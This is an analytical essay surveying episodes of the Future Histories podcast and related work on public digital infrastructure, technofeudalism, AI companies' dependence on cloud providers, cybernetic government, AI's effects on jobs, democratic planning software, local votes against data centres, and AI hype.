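*Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (Rikap, Durand et al., 2024) proposes a public alternative to Big Tech's digital stack, the layers that digital services rely on, from chips and data centres to cloud platforms, models and applications. More than forty people and organisations contributed to the paper in under two months. Groos also cites it in his show notes for the 2026 episode with Holly Jean Buck.

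Under the proposal, non-profit international consortia would run data centres and rent out processing. New public institutions, with representatives of states and civil society, would run search engines and large general-purpose AI models as a commons. Companies could sell their own applications in a public marketplace. Governments would buy their digital services there and end their contracts with Big Tech as soon as the law allowed.

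The grocery start-up would still compete with other businesses. It would rent processing from a consortium and adapt an open model, and it could leave without losing access to either. The planned economy that Groos took from Saros has no competing private firms, so this proposal is much less radical.

Rikap insists on the marketplace because public computing power alone wouldn't be enough. The European Union's "AI factories" offer computing power, but companies still need somewhere to sell. Even Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which develop models on their own processors, depend on Big Tech's clouds to sell those models as a service. Rikap is also sceptical of Gaia-X, a European project to connect many separate data services, because using it takes more skill than renting from one cloud. This is a fair explanation of why earlier alternatives struggled, since small companies choose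 Amazon largely for convenience. A public stack would have to be convenient too.

Rikap and colleagues want taxes on large digital companies' revenues and on their use of freely harvested data to help pay for all this. They also want international collective bargaining for the people who label and clean data, and a ban on software that violates workers' fundamental rights. They would go further and forbid technologies that replace labour "without offering meaningful alternatives". The effect would depend largely on who decides what counts as meaningful, and a strict reading could rule out a lot of useful automation.

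Rikap says the costs are substantial and wants countries to share them. One model for the proposed research agency is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which spends well under two billion Swiss francs a year, far less than frontier AI costs. Rikap concedes that Europe has little chance of catching up soon with Nvidia in designing AI chips or with the Taiwanese company TSMC in making them, and suggests that public bodies buy chips together. These bodies would still pay rent to Nvidia. The public stack could start with a single sector such as healthcare, which seems the most practical version of the plan.

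Guaranteed government purchases would give the stack a market but would also bring back Kornai's problem. If hospitals have to buy from the public marketplace, the people running its data centres have less reason to fix a slow or unreliable service. Competition among the applications wouldn't help much, since they would all run on the same machines.

Rikap wants an autonomous governing body that includes unions and civil society, and whose members serve staggered terms, so that no government can use the system to spy on its citizens. But governments would pay for the system and be its main customers, which would give them a lot of influence over any board.

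European policy has so far adopted more of this proposal's ideas on sovereignty than on democracy. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, found that most measures in the EU's 2026 technology sovereignty package aim at strategic autonomy and industrial capacity. The package has much less on how to govern critical digital systems. A European cloud company could collect the same rents as Amazon and give its customers no more say than Amazon does.

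### The technofeudalism dispute

In February 2026 Groos interviewed Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister, for S03E57. Varoufakis is the best-known advocate of the technofeudalism thesis, which holds that capitalism "has been replaced by something worse", a phrase Aylett quotes in a review of Cédric Durand's book on the subject. Varoufakis argues that the new order runs on "cloud capital", the networked machines and algorithms that shape people's behaviour. In his view, its owners charge other businesses for access to customers, much as a lord charged peasants for access to land, and this rent has replaced profit as the main driver of the economy.

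In Durand's version, capitalism is changing at its digital frontier. Capitalists normally have to innovate to survive, but Durand argues that the digital giants increasingly gain by predation, using monopolies and rents that depend on political support. Morozov objects that capitalism has always relied partly on such means, so the feudal label is unnecessary. Critics also worry that exaggerating how much has changed would lead people to discard criticisms of capitalism that still apply.

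Rikap agrees with neither side entirely. A feudal lord could collect rent for generations without improving anything, but Microsoft, which Rikap ranked fourth in the world for business spending on research, would soon lose its lead if it stopped investing. Companies also still exploit labour. Rikap nonetheless rejects Morozov's "capitalism as usual" because intellectual monopolies stop new techniques from spreading to other firms, which prevents much of the growth that innovation normally brings. In 2023, Rikap forecast that this would probably lead to stagnation and more inequality.

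The comparison with the lord is the most useful part of the dispute because one can check whether companies invest. Rikap pointed out in 2023 that Microsoft held cash and short-term investments worth 78 per cent of its 2021 revenue, money it could have put to productive use. That criticism has held up poorly, because the cloud companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which looks little like feudalism or hoarding. The spending doesn't show whether knowledge now spreads more slowly between firms.

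The label seems to make little practical difference. Durand and Rikap disagree about it and still wrote the stack proposal together.

### Rikap's theory in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good test case because it is a leading AI company without a public cloud business. In November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Rikap had already described in the Common Wealth report how a cloud company can get its investment back when the start-up spends the money on that company's cloud.

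This fits Rikap's 2025 description of Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral as tenants of the big clouds. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* likewise predicts that cloud owners will be best placed to profit from AI, because developers need ever more computing power to train and run their models.

But Anthropic also rents from Amazon and Google, which makes it harder for any one of the three to dictate terms. Its models compete with Google's, so it is an unusual subordinate. A cloud company that builds for one very large customer also comes to depend on that customer.

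OpenAI has also loosened its ties to Microsoft since Rikap called it a Microsoft "satellite" in 2024. Under an agreement the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept a stake of about 27 per cent but gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, which left OpenAI freer to use other suppliers. OpenAI remained a very large customer, promising to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

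Chinese open-weight models pose a different challenge. Their makers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. When DeepSeek released a strong one in January 2025, Varoufakis (2025), in *Cloud capital vs AI*, compared the shock to Sputnik and wrote that the company had built it "on a shoestring". *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, disputes this because the low cost DeepSeek reported left out its investment in chips, including about $80 million for one set of 10,000. By December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the strongest public models.

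In a 2025 piece for Common Wealth, Rikap replies that American cloud companies win either way. Microsoft quickly added DeepSeek's model to its cloud, where it joined more than 1,800 others, according to the trade publication Cloud Wars. Customers who use it there still pay Microsoft for the processing.

But the customer pays less for the model. Suppose half of the grocery start-up's €30 cloud bill was for a closed model that only one company offered. The start-up could get an open model of similar quality from any provider or run it on its own machines, so nobody could charge much more for it than the processing costs. Rents from owning models are therefore much less secure than rents from owning data centres, as long as companies keep releasing good models for free.

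Open models would also make the public stack cheaper, because its research agency could adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Rikap warns that adopting Chinese technology would only replace one dependence with another. That is a bigger worry for a service that runs in China than for a downloaded model, which its maker can't switch off. Even with downloaded models, Europeans would still depend on Chinese companies for the next version.

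## Episodes from mid-2025 to late 2026 on AI futures, digital government and work

Rikap's theory explains how technology companies gain power over other companies. In June 2025 Groos returned to power over people, and to cybernetics, in an interview with the philosopher Jan Overwijk. Max Weber and the Frankfurt School had described capitalism as a system that becomes ever more rigid and calculable, like an assembly line. In *Cybernetic Capitalism* (2025), Overwijk draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to revise this account, arguing that companies now also gain by staying open to what they can't calculate. On a video platform, for example, people upload whatever songs or jokes they like, the software measures what holds attention, and the company sells advertising next to it. The users have a lot of freedom, but the company controls the rule that determines who gets seen.

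### Anna-Verena Nosthoff on government by feedback

Nosthoff, who had discussed wearables on the podcast in 2020, returned on 26 January 2026 for a live episode about her new book, *Kybernetik und Kritik* ("Cybernetics and Critique"). In *Interview with German Media Theorist Anna-Verena Nosthoff on Cybernetics and Criticism*, Lovink (2026) calls the book a "majestic 660-page study" of eight decades of theory about digital government.

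The homeostat, a machine that Groos lists in the show notes, illustrates the basic idea. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built it in the late 1940s from four connected units, each of which disturbed the others. When the needle on one unit left its permitted range, that unit switched to another setting at random. Switching continued until all four needles stayed within range, so the machine became stable without any information about what had disturbed it.

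In *Zwischen Science-Fiction und Science Fact*, Nosthoff and Maschewski find the hope of governing this way in joint projects by technology companies, think tanks and states. The projects' backers want politics to run smoothly on data, without long arguments. But a political conflict is more than a deviation from a target value. If tenants protest against high rents, a measure of unrest would improve whether the city lowered the rents or made it harder for the tenants to organise.

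Millions of users supply the feedback on a platform like X, but its owner can order a new ranking formula overnight. Elon Musk describes X as a "cybernetic superintelligence", according to Suhrkamp's *Cybernetics and Critique / Kybernetik und Kritik*. He reasoned that users interact billions of times a day, so the network as a whole behaves like a mind. But in February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had raised the ranking of Musk's own posts by a factor of 1,000, after his post about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's.

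Nosthoff calls this kind of rule "cybernetic authoritarianism". *Cybernetic Authoritarianism* (University of Hamburg, 2026), the announcement of a lecture she gave that May, lists three examples: X, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and the hype about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can. DOGE, a team at first led by Musk, cut American government agencies in 2025.

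A case that ProPublica reported in June 2025 fits the argument. It shows that a tool can have power over people even if it works badly, as long as somebody with authority acts on its output. A DOGE engineer used an AI model to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. The model received only the opening pages of each contract, and it valued some worth about $35,000 at $34 million. The department still cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list.

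It is less clear how much of this comes from cybernetics. Francis Hunger (2026), replying to Lovink's interview on the mailing list nettime before reading the book, asked whether cybernetics had ever been more than an academic endeavour and pointed out that much of computing grew out of bureaucracy. DOGE supports this objection, since it relied on files and budget powers that American agencies had long held. Cybernetics helps explain why someone like Musk would expect measurement to replace argument, but it doesn't explain how he got the authority to try it.

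The show notes mention several possible remedies. On Mastodon, a social network spread over many independent servers, users who dislike one server's rules can move to another. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling. The American legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that data about one person reveals things about similar people, so decisions about its use should be collective. Her approach goes furthest towards letting people choose a platform's target, but it is the least tested. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Interview with Anna-Verena Nosthoff* (2026), Lovink concludes that "no overall alternatives are in place".

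### The TESCREAL critique

Groos's notes for the Nosthoff episode also link to "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), in which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres ask why companies want to build AGI at all. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, and extropians were an early libertarian branch of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to increase suddenly, and cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space. Rationalists are an online community devoted to better reasoning, effective altruists try to do the most good per dollar, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

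Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of enhanced humans or digital minds filling the universe. They trace the vision to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted both transhumanism and eugenics. In their view, the promise of utopia attracts funding for AGI and serves as an excuse for the harm its development does now, for instance to badly paid data workers.

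Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it has to carry, but a system meant to do anything has no complete list of conditions to test, so nobody can show that it is safe. They therefore recommend building systems for defined tasks.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had answered an earlier version of the critique in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023). They object that the label turns quarrelling movements into something like a plot and leaves out the socialists and feminists who have hoped that technology would free people from drudgery and biological limits. One example in Groos's notes is Laboria Cuboniks, a feminist collective that urges readers in its manifesto to change nature where it is unjust.

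Hughes and Sennesh make the stronger argument about history. An idea can have disreputable origins and still be right, and ordinary commercial rivalry explains much of the race to AGI. Longtermists also disagree about AI, with some working at the leading companies and others campaigning to stop them. But the paper's engineering argument, which is its strongest part, doesn't depend on the history. Companies can and do test a general model for particular uses, but they can't test it for uses nobody has thought of.

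### Aaron Benanav on jobs

In October and November 2025, Groos devoted two episodes to the social theorist Aaron Benanav's essay "Beyond Capitalism". Benanav wants an economy that pursues several goals at once, such as good work and ecological repair, instead of maximising profit or output. The episodes' reading list includes works on Keynes and on bringing finance under social control, which suggests that they were mainly about investment, and it is unclear whether they covered automation. But Benanav's book *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020) makes an argument that applies directly to AI.

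The argument starts from the fact that employment growth roughly equals output growth minus growth in output per worker. If an industry's output grows by 5 per cent a year and its output per worker by 4 per cent, employment grows by about 1 per cent. If output growth later falls to 1 per cent and productivity growth to 2 per cent, employment shrinks by about 1 per cent a year. Jobs disappear even though productivity is rising only half as fast as before, because output growth has slowed even more.

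Benanav thinks something like this happened to manufacturing from the 1970s, when more and more countries built factories to supply the same world markets. Workers moved into services, where productivity usually rises slowly, so the whole economy slowed down. Since most people can't afford to stay unemployed for long, they took insecure or part-time work. In his view, weak demand for labour produces bad jobs more than mass unemployment, and people who blame robots are wrong about the cause.

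The evidence from 2026 is mixed. A Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, with a title that begins "No Widespread Displacement", reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France's "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

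Benanav's theory would predict the Canadian result, since a general slowdown hurts young people looking for work in any field. The American and French results are harder to explain that way. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as software companies hiring too many people during the pandemic, but AI is a plausible cause of part of it.

None of these studies refutes Benanav's theory, which is about the whole economy over decades. But the theory offers little reassurance about the future. Benanav argues that earlier machines raised productivity too slowly to explain the shortage of good jobs. If AI makes output per worker grow much faster than sales, the same subtraction predicts that machines will cause job losses.

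### Digital technology in *Creative Construction*

An economy with several goals needs a way to compare them, and advocates of planning propose software for this, among other uses. The title of Groos and Sorg's collection *Creative Construction* reverses "creative destruction", Joseph Schumpeter's phrase for how new products and firms ruin old ones. A German edition followed in 2026, and on 11 June the editors discussed it with the Japanese philosopher Kohei Saito before an audience in Hamburg.

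Future Histories' *Creative Construction and the Struggle over Progress* (2026) points listeners to the book's chapters on planning models by Jakob Heyer, Stefan Meretz and Simon Sutterlütti. Heyer has also worked with Zeug and Lutosch on "holistic accounting", which tracks a product's economic, social and ecological effects.

In a made-up example, a city could renovate a district in 100,000 hours of work with 2,000 tonnes of carbon emissions, or in 130,000 hours with 1,000 tonnes. Using such accounts, software can add up the hours and emissions along every supply chain and calculate that the cleaner method takes 30 extra hours for each tonne it saves. It can't determine whether saving a tonne is worth 30 hours, so in a democratic plan, the people who would do the work and live with the emissions have to decide.

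Meretz and Sutterlütti want an economy without money or any obligation to work. People would see what others need and choose what to take on, much as a Wikipedia editor sees that an article is missing and writes it. Software would mainly list those needs. It is less clear who would do unpleasant work such as cleaning sewers.

Groos's position is close to these ideas. In the catalogue model of the 2021 article, computers register wishes and direct resources, but Groos hasn't proposed letting an AI choose the plan. The notes for the Hamburg event link to Rikap's roadmap for European digital sovereignty, so the discussion of who should own the computers at least includes public infrastructure.

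Public ownership could still leave control with ministries, and Groos seems wary of that. INDEP's *Podcast Interview with Jan Groos on Postcapitalism and Creative Construction* (2026) lists the "in-and-against-the-state" principle among the topics of a conversation with another podcast. The phrase comes from a British pamphlet of 1979 and describes people who work within public institutions while resisting how those institutions treat the public. This is a sensible attitude for a nurse or a social worker, but it still leaves open who could overrule a government that ran the catalogue of everybody's needs.

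Saito has more doubts about large technical systems. In *Slow Down*, he borrows the French philosopher André Gorz's distinction between "open" technologies, which people can use and control together, and "locking" technologies, such as nuclear power, which make people depend on experts and owners. A catalogue on a modest public server could be open in this sense, but a data centre that costs billions looks much more like a locking technology, whoever owns it.

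The keywords for the Hamburg episode also include "WartimePlanning". Wartime governments showed that states can redirect whole industries within months, but they did it by command, often in secret, and for a goal that hardly anyone disputed, advantages that democratic planners would not have.

In July 2026 the historian of science Orit Halpern brought Hayek back into the discussion. Dartmouth's *AI, Neo-Liberal Economics and Reactionary Politics* (2025) describes an earlier lecture she gave on how neoliberal economics, neuroscience and AI converged. One link is Hayek's book on the mind, *The Sensory Order* (1952), in which he describes perception as arising from connections between nerve cells without a central overseer. Frank Rosenblatt cited Hayek when he presented the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958.

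This history makes AI an odd tool for a central planner. A neural network learns by adjusting a very large number of connections, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. That may be fine for forecasting how much bread a city's residents will eat. But if a planning board closes a factory, the workers are entitled to a reason they can dispute, which a network's output doesn't provide.

### Promised futures and data centres

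Groos's guests on 30 August 2026, the Mainz sociologists Sascha Dickel and Marc Mölders, discussed how a society deals with its futures. The notes refer to Luhmann's term "present futures", the futures that people imagine now, which may differ completely from what happens. These imagined futures have effects even if they turn out to be wrong. When investors expect demand for AI to multiply, they build data centres, and a town has to live with the building whether or not the demand arrives. Dickel's book *Prototyping Society* (2019) is about a related effect, in which a prototype lets people experience a technology as if its future had already begun, so the discussion easily moves from whether they want it to how they will use it.

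The notes also link to a text by Mark Zuckerberg from that month, "The Future is for Everyone", and to a reply in Tech Policy Press. In Groos's summary, Zuckerberg is criticised for a lack of collectivity and for "AI individualism". Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that Meta wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" for their own goals, and contrasted this with companies that would use AI centrally to automate all valuable work.

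The charge is only partly fair, because people can use personal tools for collective purposes. An assistant that helps one tenant write a complaint can also help fifty tenants found an association. But individuals can't make some decisions alone, such as where a data centre goes or how a region divides the cost of its electricity.

American voters made such decisions on 3 November 2026, when they sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure". CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. Capital B's "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects" reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

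These places aren't a random sample, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. Still, the votes show that people with no say over an AI company can sometimes stop it from building. This power is limited, because the company can often try the next county, and a town that refuses a data centre gains no influence over what the AI is used for.

Holly Jean Buck's episode of 11 October dealt with ending the fossil fuel industry. Buck, an environmental social scientist, argues in *Ending Fossil Fuels* that a net zero emissions target isn't enough, because it lets companies keep extracting oil and gas as long as somebody promises to remove the carbon. Buck wants governments to plan the industry's decline. The show notes mention orphaned wells, which have no solvent owner and which the public usually pays to plug.

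AI can help find undocumented wells. In 2024, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory trained a model to recognise well symbols on old maps and found 1,301 possible undocumented wells in four American counties. Someone still has to pay to plug them. Data centres could also leave costs for others to pay, since a utility that builds power lines for one large customer may have to recover the cost from households if that customer leaves. A local authority can ask for a deposit before construction starts, which is much easier than finding the owner afterwards.

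Two weeks later Groos discussed planning again, this time with Lukas Oberndorfer of the Vienna Chamber of Labour. If the podcast keeps to its usual schedule, at least two more episodes will have followed by early December.

### AI hype

The word "hype" comes up often in this debate. A critic who uses it may think that AI can't do what its makers promise, or that it can but the benefits will go mainly to its owners.

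The first doubt is now much harder to defend. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

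AI has also solved a problem close to the planning debate. Linear programming finds the best plan when resources are limited and effects are proportional. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated method whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the figures have. In "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!", the researcher Sophie Huiberts counts finding such a method among the two big open problems in optimisation. Hayek's objection still applies, because the method won't help a planner whose figures are wrong.

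The doubt still has some merit when it comes to ordinary work. "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", also from November, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and rated their own output above better human work. Fable's score is hardly evidence of empty promises, but an employer who replaced its researchers with these models would get worse research.

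Critics can exaggerate too. Nosthoff and Maschewski's *Democracy as Data* discusses Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that claimed to steer voters with psychological profiles, and cites a complaint that the debate had split into blind acceptance and one-sided criticism. People who warned of mind control had in effect believed the company's advertising. The British data regulator concluded in 2020 that the company had mostly used common methods.

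The second doubt grows as the models improve, because a model that can do a researcher's job gives its owner more bargaining power than one that can't. Mathematicians are free to study and use the new method for linear programming, but OpenAI decides who may use the system that found it and at what price.
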